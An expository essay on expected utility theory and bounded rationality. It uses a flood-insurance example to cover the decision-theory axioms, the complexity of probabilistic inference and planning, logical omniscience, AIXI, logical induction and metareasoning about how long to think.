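# Ideal decision theory and the design of bounded agents

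## The theory of ideal choice and the four questions asked of it

Decision theory is the study of how agents choose, and how they ought to choose, when they are unsure what their options will lead to. Much of it concerns an ideal agent, an imagined chooser with coherent beliefs and preferences for whom calculation takes no time or effort. People and machines are bounded agents, with limited time, memory, data and computing power. A method of choice that works well for them may be nothing like the calculation an ideal agent could carry out. Moral philosophers have argued since at least the 1950s about whether this kind of difference counts against a theory, and the same argument has returned with the question of which decision procedures to build into artificial agents.

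The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility theory as the prevailing account of what an ideal agent would choose. Critics have developed rival theories around four difficulties: infinite value, goods that are hard to compare, imprecise probabilities and risk aversion. A rival would still be a theory of ideal choice, so it would also leave a gap between theory and workable method.

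Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, traces the theory to letters about gambling between Fermat and Pascal in 1654, when the quantity to maximise was money. Nicolas Bernoulli then raised a problem for maximising money by describing a game in which a coin is tossed until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if the first toss is heads, and it doubles with every tail before the first head. Each possible length of the game adds a dollar to the average winnings, which are therefore infinite, yet most people would pay only a small sum to play. Daniel Bernoulli and Gabriel Cramer independently proposed replacing money with utility, a measure of what an outcome is worth to the person who gets it.

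### Expected utility and a flood policy

To apply the theory one lists the options open to the agent and the states of the world that bear on how they turn out. Write P(s) for the probability the agent gives to state s, and U(a, s) for the utility of the outcome that option a has in that state. The expected utility of a is then

EU(a) = Σₛ P(s) · U(a, s)

which is the sum, over all the states, of probability times utility. A choice is rational, on this theory, if no other available option has a higher sum.

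Suppose a household on a flood plain has $360,000, including $320,000 in its house. It estimates a 1 in 100 chance of a ruinous flood this year, and an insurer offers full cover for $4,000. To keep the arithmetic easy, we can assume that the household's utility is the square root of its wealth, so each extra dollar matters less the wealthier it is.

| | No flood (P = 0.99) | Flood (P = 0.01) | Average wealth | Expected utility |
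|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insure | $356,000 (utility 596.66) | $356,000 (utility 596.66) | $356,000 | 596.66 |
| Do not insure | $360,000 (utility 600) | $40,000 (utility 200) | $356,800 | 596.00 |

Insurance lowers the household's expected wealth by $800 but raises its expected utility, because with square-root utility a fall to $40,000 reduces utility more than in proportion to the dollars lost. The break-even premium is $4,784. It leaves the insured household with $355,216, whose square root is exactly 596, the same as the household's expected utility without insurance.

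The flood has the same probability in both rows because buying insurance does not affect whether it floods. When the probability of a state varies with the option, the formula needs a separate probability of that state for each option. Causal and evidential decision theorists disagree about whether the option must affect the state, or whether it is enough that choosing the option would be evidence of the state.

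### What the axioms require and what the theorems prove

That example used the square root without justification, and a sceptic may doubt that households have any such function. The modern defence of expected utility starts from preferences and derives the numbers from them.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern gave the best-known derivation in 1944. Their options are lotteries, which yield each of several outcomes with a known probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) presents their axioms as four conditions on an agent's preferences among lotteries. Completeness requires the agent to prefer one of any two lotteries or be indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that an agent who likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, also like C at least as much as A. Continuity requires that if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and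 C is exactly as good to the agent as B. Independence requires that when two lotteries offer the same chance of the same prize, that common part does not affect which one the agent prefers.

The usual argument for transitivity is the money pump. Someone who will swap A for B and B for C, and will then pay a little to swap C back for A, ends up with A and less money than before, and the cycle can repeat. Completeness is less widely accepted. Thoma's example is a lifelong resident of Germany who has never formed a preference between living in Nebraska and living in Wyoming. Many theorists require only that such a person could form the missing preferences without violating the other axioms.

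Independence is the axiom that people most famously violate. Suppose one of a hundred tickets will be drawn. In a first choice, one option pays $2,400 whichever ticket is drawn, and the other pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last. Many people take the sure $2,400. In a second choice, one option pays $2,400 on 34 tickets and the other pays $2,500 on 33 of them, and many people choose the larger prize. The second choice differs from the first only in that the 66 tickets that paid $2,400 under both options now pay nothing under either, so an agent who satisfies independence must choose the same way both times. The economist Maurice Allais posed a problem of this kind in 1953, and theorists still disagree about whether it shows an error in people's choices or a flaw in the axiom.

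Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if one can assign utilities to the outcomes such that the agent ranks every lottery by its expected utility. These utilities are derived from the preferences. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok must have utility 3/4, but if we set Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok must be 4. The zero and unit of the scale are conventions, and only the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities are meaningful.

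Savage's theorem of 1954 covers the harder case in which probabilities are not given, as with floods. Savage's options, which he called acts, assign an outcome to each state of the world. He assumed that preferences among acts are complete and transitive, and that states in which two acts have the same outcome make no difference to the choice between them (the "sure-thing principle", a close relative of independence). Two further axioms separate belief from desire: the ranking of outcomes does not depend on the state, and which of two events an agent would rather bet on does not depend on the size of the prize. The last two axioms, which are technical, are that the agent is not indifferent among all acts, and that the states can be divided so finely that changing the outcome on one part never overturns a strict preference. Savage derived a utility function and, more surprisingly, a unique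 probability function from preferences that satisfy these axioms. The idea is that a person who would rather win a prize on heads than the same prize on tails evidently thinks heads more likely. The theorem demands a lot of the agent, who must have preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including (in Thoma's example) an act that brings great happiness even if the apocalypse comes tomorrow.

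Both theorems establish that a coherent agent can be represented as maximising expected utility, but neither implies anything about what goes on inside the agent. A householder who copies every choice from a list left by her grandmother satisfies the axioms without calculating anything, as long as her grandmother was consistent. Someone who calculates before every choice but often makes mistakes may break the axioms daily. In their 1988 chapter *Descriptive, Normative, and Prescriptive Interactions in Decision Making*, Bell, Raiffa and Tversky wrote that consistent choosers must behave as if they had probabilities and utilities inside them and had calculated with these. They called the idea that the numbers are really there for an analyst to uncover a "Platonic myth".

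Philosophers disagree about what utilities are. Those whom Thoma calls constructivists treat them as only a convenient summary of preferences, so the advice to maximise expected utility amounts to the advice to keep one's preferences consistent. Realists think utility measures something in the mind, such as strength of desire, and that an agent can have utilities and fail to maximise them. Even a realist needs an argument beyond the theorem, because when one description fits an agent, others may fit too.

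### Four questions about one policy

Bell and colleagues argued against the usual division of the subject into an "is" and an "ought", and added a third question about how to help people choose. Building artificial agents raises a fourth question, about how to design them. The flood policy can illustrate all four questions.

The descriptive question is whether households actually buy the policy, and how far the premium, a neighbour's ruined cellar or the wording of the brochure influences them. Researchers answer it by observation, and a study that Bell and colleagues discuss shows how much wording can matter. McNeil and her co-workers described two treatments for lung cancer to 238 patients, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians. Nobody died during treatment B, compared with 10 in 100 during treatment A, but fewer of the B patients were alive after five years. Some participants were given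 these facts as numbers of deaths and others as numbers of survivors. Of those given the numbers of deaths, 61 per cent preferred treatment B, compared with 37 per cent of those given the numbers of survivors.

The normative question is which choice is rational, given the household's probabilities and utilities. Under expected utility theory, the household should insure at any premium below $4,784, regardless of how it reaches its decision. A survey in which most households did otherwise would not refute that answer. Bell and colleagues judge a normative theory by whether it is an acceptable idealisation of rational choice, which people settle largely by arguing over axioms and cases.

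The prescriptive question is how to help this household choose better, given its members' nerves and skill at arithmetic. An adviser might point out that a 1 per cent chance each year comes to about 26 per cent over a thirty-year mortgage. That is true, but it is also the kind of change in wording that swayed the patients. Presenting the facts both ways does not solve the problem. When McNeil's team did so, the answers were close to those of people who had seen only deaths, and most participants who learned that they had contradicted themselves wanted to revise something but could not say which answer to give up. Bell and colleagues thought that the best advice for some clients is to carry on as before. The test of prescriptive advice is whether people decide better for taking it, and Bell and colleagues acknowledged that they could cite no trial comparing people trained in expected utility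 analysis, the method they favoured, with a control group.

The design question is which procedure to build, or to adopt as a standing habit. For example, a firm writing software that buys insurance for a hundred thousand households could have the program elicit each client's utilities and run the full calculation, or it could use a rule such as "insure against any loss of more than half the client's wealth, and nothing smaller". Unlike the adviser, who has to take the chooser as he is, the firm makes the chooser. It therefore wants to know how well a procedure does across all the cases it will meet, taking into account the resources needed to run it.

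An objection to one kind of answer may not count against another. Suppose people sometimes pick an option even though an alternative gives them at least as good a chance of reaching every level of outcome, and a better chance of reaching some. Bell and colleagues observe that a theory on which that choice is rational fails as a normative theory. A psychologist, however, needs to explain why people make the choice, and an adviser tries to keep them from making that mistake.

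### Criterion and decision procedure

The normative question and the design question are easy to confuse because the formula for expected utility looks like an instruction. The formula can be used as a criterion that a choice must meet to be rational, however the agent arrived at it. It can also be used as a decision procedure, in which the agent lists the possible states, estimates their probabilities, calculates the expected utility of each option and compares the results. Thoma calls the second use "action-guiding" and remarks that expected utility could be a good normative theory but a bad action-guiding one. This would be true if most people misjudge expected utilities and do better with simple heuristics, which are rules of choice that ignore some of the available information.

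MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) uses chess as an illustration. Checkmate defines winning, but looking only for checkmate is close to useless as a method of play, since it gives a player no guidance on the first move. Players instead rely on rules of thumb such as opening with the king's pawn, not bringing the queen out early, and valuing a rook above a bishop. These rules are not part of the definition of winning, and nobody who loses a game takes the loss as evidence that the definition is wrong.

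A dispute about act utilitarianism did much to make the distinction common. Classic act utilitarianism is a version of act consequentialism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* defines as the claim that an act is morally right if and only if it maximises the good. Critics argued that nobody could live by this. A person on a riverbank who stops to compare the consequences of saving a drowning man with those of leaving him has in effect left him. The critics also argued that the claim leads to a regress. An agent choosing between A and B has a third option, C, which is to calculate first. Calculating whether to do C is a fourth option, and so on without end. Utilitarians such as J. J. C. Smart answered with rules of thumb (keep promises, tell the truth), and the critics replied that the agent must still work out, case by case, whether to trust the rule.

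Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, held that such arguments fail because they confuse an account of what makes acts right with a procedure for making decisions. Bales (1973), in the Polish article *Czego należy oczekiwać od utylitaryzmu czynów?* ("What should one expect of act utilitarianism?"), set out the reasoning at length and identified an assumption that the critics shared with the utilitarians. Both supposed that anyone who accepts the utilitarian account of rightness must also choose by estimating and comparing the likely consequences of each alternative. Without that assumption, the objections do not count against the account of rightness. The right acts may be those with the best consequences even if estimating consequences is a hopeless way to find them. Bales borrows an example from Plato, in which Socrates asks Euthyphro what makes pious things pious, and a correct answer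 need not help anyone decide which act to perform.

Bales did not argue that act utilitarianism is true, and he granted that its defenders had contributed to the confusion. Smart, for instance, had written that the utilitarian criterion is meant to help people choose. Other consequentialists separate the decision procedure from the criterion of rightness. Eggleston (2014), in *Act utilitarianism*, calls positions like those of R. M. Hare and Peter Railton "indirect utilitarianism". Hooker, in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, explains why consequentialists should prescribe a procedure in which rules dominate.

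The reply does not carry over to decision theory unchanged. Bales was discussing objective rightness, which is a poor guide because it depends on the actual consequences of an act, including those nobody could foresee. Expected utility depends on the agent's own probabilities and utilities. If realists are right about these, the agent already has all the inputs to the calculation, and the main obstacle to using the criterion is the work of setting up the problem and solving it. That work is heavy because Savage's states are meant to include everything relevant to the agent. The two columns of the flood table leave out partial floods, the insurer's solvency and the resale value of the house. Thoma raises the possibility that an agent should sometimes settle for a coarse table even when she is fairly sure the full one would give a different answer, so long as the coarse answer is close enough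 and saves deliberation.

The chess analogy may also be too favourable to the ideal theory. The rules of chess stipulate what winning is, but what makes a choice rational is in dispute, and might depend partly on what agents can and cannot do. José Luis Bermúdez argues for a close connection of this sort in *Decision Theory and Rationality*, which Buchak (2009) reviews. On his view, we ought to bring our judgements into line with the axioms only because we deliberate from those judgements, so a theory that cannot guide deliberation has no authority to assess its results. Buchak finds it more plausible that a theory can be normative without being useful for guiding action. On Bermúdez's own account, an agent cannot use the theory to deliberate about some of what we assess, such as whether she framed her problem sensibly. This is a good reply, but it shows only that assessment can sometimes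 reach further than guidance, not that a theory could keep its authority while guiding nobody in anything.

### Acts, procedures and agents

Expected utility can be used to judge rules as well as single acts. Suppose that the software firm's half-of-wealth rule is the best one it can run, and that one year the premium on the flood plain rises to $5,000. The program still buys the policy, which gives the household an expected utility of 595.82, slightly below the 596 it would have had uninsured. The purchase is therefore irrational by the expected utility criterion, even though the program followed the best available rule. The two judgments are consistent because they assess different things, the purchase and the rule.

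We can evaluate whole agents as well as their acts. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Causal decision theorists consider an option rational if it can be expected to cause the best results. MacAskill holds that they can say both that defecting is the right act and that a cooperator is the right sort of person to be. Other people can often tell what sort of person they are dealing with, and they offer opportunities accordingly.

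Writers use "decision theory" for both the criterion and the procedure, and some disputes depend on which one is meant. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose functional decision theory as a rival to the causal and evidential theories. It says that an agent should choose as if fixing the output of its decision function wherever that function is run. MacAskill objects that they argue mostly from how much utility each theory's followers would collect over a lifetime. He says this compares procedures, whereas the older theories are criteria for acts. He adds that all three would do badly as procedures, since no human brain could run any of them from moment to moment. He expects the answer to what we should code into an AI to be much messier than any of the three, and to depend on the agent's world and computing resources.

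Suppose a criterion picks out the rational option as the one that scores highest on some quantity. The corresponding procedure is to compute that quantity for every option and choose the option with the highest score. Suppose also that this is a bad procedure to build into a bounded agent, perhaps because it never finishes, uses more resources than its results justify, or leaves agents with less of the quantity than another procedure would. Bales's reply would leave the criterion intact, while Bermúdez's view puts it in doubt. This leaves open whether a criterion is undermined when its corresponding procedure is a bad design for bounded agents.

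## Why no physical agent can carry out the ideal calculation

Working through the expected utility formula for the flood policy takes half a page, because the table has two options and two states. In larger problems, every step, from listing the states to revising their probabilities and comparing plans, soon requires more time or memory than any machine has. For the most general ideal agent that anyone has defined exactly, no program can do the calculation at all.

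### Small worlds

Suppose a decision depends on 100 yes-or-no facts, such as whether the river rises, whether the insurer stays solvent and whether the house sells next year. Each combination of answers is a separate state, so there are 2¹⁰⁰ states, or about 1.27 × 10³⁰. A machine that wrote down a billion billion of them every second would need about 40,000 years to list them all. Savage's acts assign an outcome to every state, so even with only two possible outcomes there would be 2 raised to the power 2¹⁰⁰ acts.

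In practice people leave nearly all of this out. Savage called the simplified problem a small world, in contrast to the grand world that contains everything relevant. A small world can lead to the wrong choice without containing any sign of the error. According to the two-column flood table, the household should decline cover at a premium of $5,000. Adding a column for a shallow flood, with a probability of 2 per cent and $20,000 of damage, reduces the chance of no flood to 97 per cent. The expected utility of going uninsured then drops from 596 to 595.66, below the 595.82 of insuring, so the household should buy the policy. It could find out for certain whether the extra column mattered only by working out the larger table, which is the work it was trying to avoid.

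### Probabilities and updating

A full probability distribution over the 100 facts needs 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 numbers, one for each state except the last, which is fixed because the total must be 1. A Bayesian network, also called a belief network, is a shorter way of writing such a distribution. It is a graph with an arrow to each variable from the variables it directly depends on, called its parents. The probability of a complete state is the product

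Pr(x₁, …, xₙ) = Πᵢ Pr(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ)

In a network of 100 binary variables where none has more than three parents, each variable needs at most eight numbers, so 800 are enough for the whole network. Shimony (1994) says in *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard* that in many interesting cases, a network reduces the size of the description from exponential to linear in the number of variables.

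A problem with a short description can still require a long calculation. After learning evidence e, the agent needs the probability of y given e, which is Pr(y, e) divided by Pr(e). Each of these is a sum over all the settings of the variables it leaves unspecified. Cooper (1990) proved in *The computational complexity of probabilistic inference using Bayesian belief networks* that computing such probabilities exactly is NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, which is time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem would yield one for every problem in NP. Most complexity theorists believe that no such algorithm exists, but nobody has proved it.

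Cooper's result holds because a network can encode the satisfiability problem, as Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*. The problem is to decide whether any assignment of true and false to the letters in a logical formula makes every clause true, where a clause is something like "A or B or not C". In the network, each letter has a variable that is true with probability 1/2, and each clause has a variable that is true exactly when the clause holds. Further variables join the clauses two at a time, until a last variable is true exactly when they all hold. The probability that this last variable is true is the proportion of assignments that satisfy the formula. Anyone who could compute it quickly could quickly solve satisfiability, which is as hard as any problem in NP. Even deciding whether a probability in a network is above zero is NP-hard, as Dagum and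 Chavez (1993) note in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks*.

Approximation does not help in general. In *Approximating probabilistic inference in Bayesian belief networks is NP-hard*, Dagum and Luby (1993) proved this both for estimates that must lie within a fixed ratio of the true probability and for estimates that must lie within a fixed distance of it. The first case follows from the encoding, because no positive number is within a fixed ratio of zero. For the second, suppose an algorithm could always estimate a conditional probability to within 0.4. Its estimate of the probability of A, given that the formula holds, would be at least 0.6 if every satisfying assignment makes A true, and at most 0.4 if none does. If the formula is satisfiable, setting A to the value the estimate makes likelier therefore leaves at least one satisfying assignment. Repeating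 this for each remaining variable would produce a complete one. Huggins adds that randomised algorithms would fail too, unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised solution, which theorists also doubt.

Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, cites Dagum and Luby when he writes that agents sometimes cannot fully calculate expected utilities. The word "sometimes" matters because these theorems concern the worst case. If the standard conjectures hold, the theorems rule out a single algorithm that is fast for every network, but many particular networks are easy. Suppose the weather on each of 100 days depends only on the day before. The network needs 199 numbers, and finding the chance of rain on the last day takes 99 short calculations, each starting from the previous day's result.

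The encoding of satisfiability relies on variables whose parents completely determine their values. Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, note that approximation is hard for networks that may contain conditional probabilities arbitrarily close to zero. They found a fast randomised method for networks without such extremes. According to Huggins, the method works if changing the values of a variable's parents never multiplies the probability of any of its values by more than a polynomial in the size of the network. Restricting the shape of the graph is less dependable, since Shimony showed that finding the single most probable explanation of the evidence remains NP-hard under various such restrictions. A designer can therefore conclude little from the NP-hardness of inference without knowing which networks the agent will meet.

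### Comparing plans

Most agents choose repeatedly and learn something between choices, so they have to compare plans as well as single acts. Suppose an agent makes five decisions in a row, with two actions available each time and one of two observations after each action. A deterministic plan must name an action for the first decision, for each of the two situations possible at the second, and for each of the four, eight and sixteen possible at the third, fourth and fifth. That makes 31 situations with two actions in each, so there are 2³¹ plans, a little over two billion. A laptop could enumerate that many, but with ten decisions there are 1,023 situations, and the number of plans has 308 digits.

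However, an algorithm does not have to examine plans one by one. If the agent always knows which state it is in, it can find the best action in each state, starting with the last decision and working backwards, without considering how it reached that state. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) studies problems in which actions change the state with known probabilities. The fully observed versions can all be solved in polynomial time.

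The problem is harder when the agent has only partial information about the state. Old observations then stay relevant, and in the example the number of possible observation histories doubles at every step. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that this version is PSPACE-complete over a finite horizon. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. It contains all of NP, and a PSPACE-complete problem is as hard as any problem in it, so Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis considered a polynomial-time algorithm even less likely for this version than for the NP-complete problems.

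These results depend on how one sets up the problem. The favorable result for full observation assumes an explicit list of states, and a robot described succinctly, by 100 yes-or-no variables, has 2¹⁰⁰ of them. Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues (2000), in *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems*, list very succinct descriptions and incomplete information among the factors that can make it impossible to find an optimal policy in polynomial time. The PSPACE result puts no limit on the size of the plan. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* restricts agents to small policies and places the search for the best one in the class NP^PP. Because that class lies between NP and PSPACE, the restriction probably makes the problem easier, though it remains hard.

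Without a finite horizon, no program can correctly decide in every case whether a good enough policy exists under partial observation. Rintanen (2001), in *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards*, cites a proof by Madani and colleagues that this problem is undecidable. Unlike the results about NP and PSPACE, this one does not rest on an unproved conjecture.

### Logical omniscience

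A coherent agent must have done a great deal of calculation before it faces any decision. If A logically implies B, the laws of probability require that B be at least as probable as A. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Call this claim B. If B is true, it follows from 1 + 1 = 2, since a necessary truth follows from anything. A coherent agent must then be as sure of B as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, and must be certain of every other logical truth as well. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience. Someone who has not calculated the digit and gives B a probability of one tenth seems sensible, but her probabilities are incoherent.

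Good recognised the problem by 1950, and Savage and Hacking took it up in 1967. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, Savage wanted a theory that accounts for the resources that thinking uses, and in which a reasoner's probabilities for remote digits match how often those digits occur. Hacking proposed relaxing the rule about implication until the agent has proved that A implies B. This leaves open what probabilities the agent should have before it finds the proof.

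The usual argument for coherence, that it protects an agent from Dutch books, does not help the person with incomplete knowledge of π. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together guarantee a loss. Suppose she thinks the digit is as likely to be even as odd, and will buy or sell for 50 cents a ticket that pays $1 if it is even. A bookmaker who has calculated the digit sells her the ticket if it is odd, buys one from her if it is even, and makes 50 cents either way. To be safe from every such bookmaker, she would have to know every logical fact that any of them might know.

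Good called estimates that a reasoner revises by thinking alone "dynamic probabilities". Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, observe that estimates made with bounded computing power cannot be expected to obey the probability laws, because satisfying those laws takes computation. An agent's expected utilities follow logically from its probabilities and utilities, but only a logically omniscient agent would know them without calculating them.

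### An ideal agent defined exactly

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is an attempt to define an agent that could learn to act well in any computable environment if computation cost nothing. At each step it takes an action a and receives a percept e, made up of an observation and a numerical reward r. Its beliefs are a weighted average, ξ, of every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. The weights come from a reference computer and favour environments with short programs. For a lifetime of m steps, the agent at step t takes the action that achieves the first maximum in

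max Σ … max Σ (rₜ + … + rₘ) · ξ(e₁ … eₘ | a₁ … aₘ)

where each maximum is over the next action and each sum is over the percepts that might follow. This is the expected utility formula applied to a whole life, with every hypothesis included and rewards as the utilities.

AIXI is uncomputable, and *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that AIXI with an infinite horizon, as originally defined, is not even limit computable. A function is limit computable if some program produces a series of provisional answers that eventually settles on the right one, even if nobody can tell when it has settled. One difficulty is that an agent may choose either of two equally good actions, but no program can in general establish that they are equally good. The other is that the original definition of value counts only futures in which the agent survives for ever.

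Leike and Hutter could remove both difficulties by allowing the agent to fall short of the best value by some small amount ε and by defining value step by step. The result is limit computable. It is still uncomputable, so a programmer who ran the approximation would never know whether the current answer was good enough to act on. They also hold that an ideal for a "perfect agent" must be limit computable, since otherwise it would be useless as a guide to practical research. On that view, an ideal can be uncomputable, but it must be possible to approximate. It is a further question whether a norm of rational choice has to meet a similar condition.

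### Beliefs for a reasoner who is still calculating

Another response is to rewrite the ideal so that a reasoner who has not finished calculating can meet it. Garrabrant and colleagues do this for beliefs by weakening the ban on Dutch books. They imagine a market in which a share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The price on day n is the reasoner's probability for the sentence that day. Meanwhile, a slow deductive process publishes proofs. The traders are polynomial-time programs that turn the history of prices into orders to buy and sell. A trader's possible gains and losses are those it would have under any assignment of truth values consistent with what has been proved so far. It exploits the market if its possible losses stay below some fixed sum while its possible gains grow without limit. A market is a logical inductor if no such trader can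 exploit it.

If the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy a share every day and, once the proof appeared, gain 50 cents a day. A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. If "A or B" is provable but neither A nor B is, a trader who buys ten shares in A at 20 cents and ten in B at 30 cents has spent $5 on holdings worth at least $10. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) contrasts this with a plain market in provability, which pays only when a proof arrives. A logical inductor can give positive probability to sentences that have no proof.

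Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a program can compute such prices. Each day, the program combines a growing list of traders into one supertrader, capping each trader's losses and giving less weight to those later in the list. It then searches for prices at which the supertrader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, whatever the truth values turn out to be. The supertrader's total gains can therefore never reach $1. If any trader could exploit the market, those gains would grow without limit, so no trader can exploit it.

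Suitable prices always exist because the traders' orders must vary continuously with the price. This holds even for a sentence that is true if and only if its own price is below 50 cents. If a trader could switch abruptly from buying below 50 cents to selling at 50 cents or above, there would be no price at which trade could settle. But if a trader's orders change continuously from buying at low prices to selling at high ones, the trader must neither buy nor sell at some price in between.

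In the limit the prices form a coherent probability distribution, with probability 1 for every theorem. Before that, the reasoner learns patterns faster than it can prove them. If a fast program can write out an endless series of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1, however long the proofs are. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy, who might reasonably have begun to trust Ramanujan's next unproved claim after checking enough of the earlier ones. If the digits of π are hard to predict, the reasoner gives "the nth digit is a 7" a probability of about 10 per cent for large n, as Savage wanted.

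No computable rule can give, for every provable sentence and every level below $1, such as 99 cents, a day after which the sentence's price will stay above that level. With such a rule, a program could decide whether any given sentence was provable by searching for a proof while watching for a price that broke the rule, and no program can decide that. Critch and Krueger add that the theory gives no useful estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" and note that it does not choose what to think about.

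### Choices for a reasoner who is still calculating

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies a similar idea to choices. In one example, an agent can choose either a sure 0.6 or the value of the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. Under the standard theory, the agent should calculate the digit and take the bet if it is 1, but no realistic agent can do that calculation. Most of us would take the 0.6, and Oesterheld and colleagues want a theory that explains why this is rational.

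Their other example shows that logical omniscience can be contradictory as well as computationally demanding. One option pays 1/2 for certain. The other pays 1 if the agent's own program, faced with this problem, takes the first option, and otherwise pays nothing. A logically omniscient agent that chose deterministically would know which option it was about to take. If it were about to take the first, the second would pay more, and if it were about to take the second, the first would pay more. No such agent can choose optimally here, even with unlimited computing power.

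Oesterheld and colleagues consider an agent that faces an endless series of decisions, with rewards between 0 and 1, and states an estimate of its reward each time it chooses. They judge the agent against a set of hypotheses, such as all those computable within some time limit. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. A "boundedly rational inductive agent" meets two conditions:

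- It does not overestimate. In the long run its estimates are on average no higher than the rewards it gets.
- It gives every hypothesis a fair trial. If a hypothesis goes on promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have followed its recommendation often enough to show that it does not keep its promises. Formally, the total of rewards minus promises over those trials must fall without limit as the rejections continue.

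For example, suppose that in each round the agent can take a sure amount x, which varies, or bet on an ever more remote binary digit of π. One hypothesis recommends the sure amount and promises exactly x. Since following it always earns x, the agent's estimate can fall below x only finitely often. Another hypothesis recommends the bet and promises slightly less than 1/2. If the agent cannot predict the digits, the bet earns more than that on average, so the estimate must also rise to about 1/2. Since the agent may not overestimate, it has to earn the larger of x and 1/2 on average. It can do so only by betting when x is below 1/2 and taking the sure amount when x is above it, in all but a vanishing proportion of rounds. In the self-referential problem, the same reasoning leads the agent to take the sure 1/2 almost always.

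An auction is enough to build such an agent. Hypotheses bid for control of each decision, and the winner pays its bid and receives the reward. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance, so that one with a poor record is occasionally tried again. The agent takes only slightly longer to run than the hypotheses it considers, but except in trivial cases it cannot run within the same time limit as they do.

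Neither theory requires omniscience, and neither guarantees much about any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues show that one can change a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days and still have a logical inductor. Likewise, an agent could make absurd choices in its first billion decisions and still satisfy Oesterheld and colleagues' criterion, because long-run averages do not depend on those decisions. They accept this, arguing that no theory could tell an agent how best to use ten hours of computing on an arbitrary problem, or at what odds to bet on an unproved conjecture. A household with a week to decide about its flood policy is in a similar position, and has to choose how much of the week to spend calculating.

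## Deciding how long to think

One way to repair the ideal is to treat thinking as an act that itself uses time and effort. In his 1967 discussion of remote digits of π, Savage asked whether his theory could make "allowance within it for the cost of thinking" or whether that would "entail paradox". Lipman's *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (1991) starts from this question.

The statistician I. J. Good distinguished two kinds of rationality. An agent with type I rationality maximises expected utility as if calculation took no time or effort. Type II rationality is "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs", a 1971 definition that Russell and Subramanian quote in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) reports that Good had already suggested in 1968 that a chess program could use the idea to decide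 which lines of play to examine. Matheson made a similar proposal, also in 1968, by adapting a method for valuing information. From the late 1980s, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed these suggestions into working programs. Their approach is a form of metareasoning, or reasoning about which reasoning to do and when to stop.

### The value of a computation

Suppose option A is worth 10, and option B is, as far as the agent can tell, equally likely to be worth 4 or 12. B is worth 8 on average, so an agent that must choose at once takes A and gets 10. If it first works out what B is worth, it will take B half the time and get 12, and take A the other half and get 10. It gets 11 on average, which is 1 more than it would get without calculating. If calculating lowers the value of the outcome by 0.5, the agent ends up with 10.5 on average and should do it. If calculating lowers the value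 by 1.5, the agent ends up with 9.5 on average and should take A straight away.

The gain comes entirely from the chance that the calculation will change the agent's choice. If A were worth 13, no result could make B the better choice, so the calculation would gain nothing even though B is uncertain. If A were worth 8, the same as B's average, the gain would be 2, the most possible in this example. An agent should therefore think hardest about choices where the options seem close in value but could turn out to differ greatly.

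Thinking longer resembles gathering information, except that the agent may already have all the information it needs. In Lipman's example, an agent chooses between $100 and a bet that pays nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it is not. The agent can read the number but does not know whether it is prime until it has done the arithmetic. Lipman represents this by letting the agent assign positive probability to logically impossible states, which it rules out by computing. A logically omniscient agent would already know the answer, so a theory of metareasoning needs a weaker account of belief than the ideal theory provides.

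The value of a computation depends on what the agent will do next as well as on the immediate result. *Learning to select computations* (2017) follows Russell and Wefald in defining it as the expected improvement in the decision from doing the computation and continuing optimally afterwards, minus the cost of all the computations involved. Hay and colleagues turn this into a decision problem in its own right. The agent's state is the list of results it has so far. In each state it can either run another computation, at a cost of c, or stop and take the option that now looks best. The agent should choose its computations, and its moment to stop, so as to maximise

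E[ maxᵢ μᵢ − c·N ]

where N is the number of computations it has run when it stops, and μᵢ is the expected utility of option i given their results. This is the expected utility formula again, with thinking among the acts.

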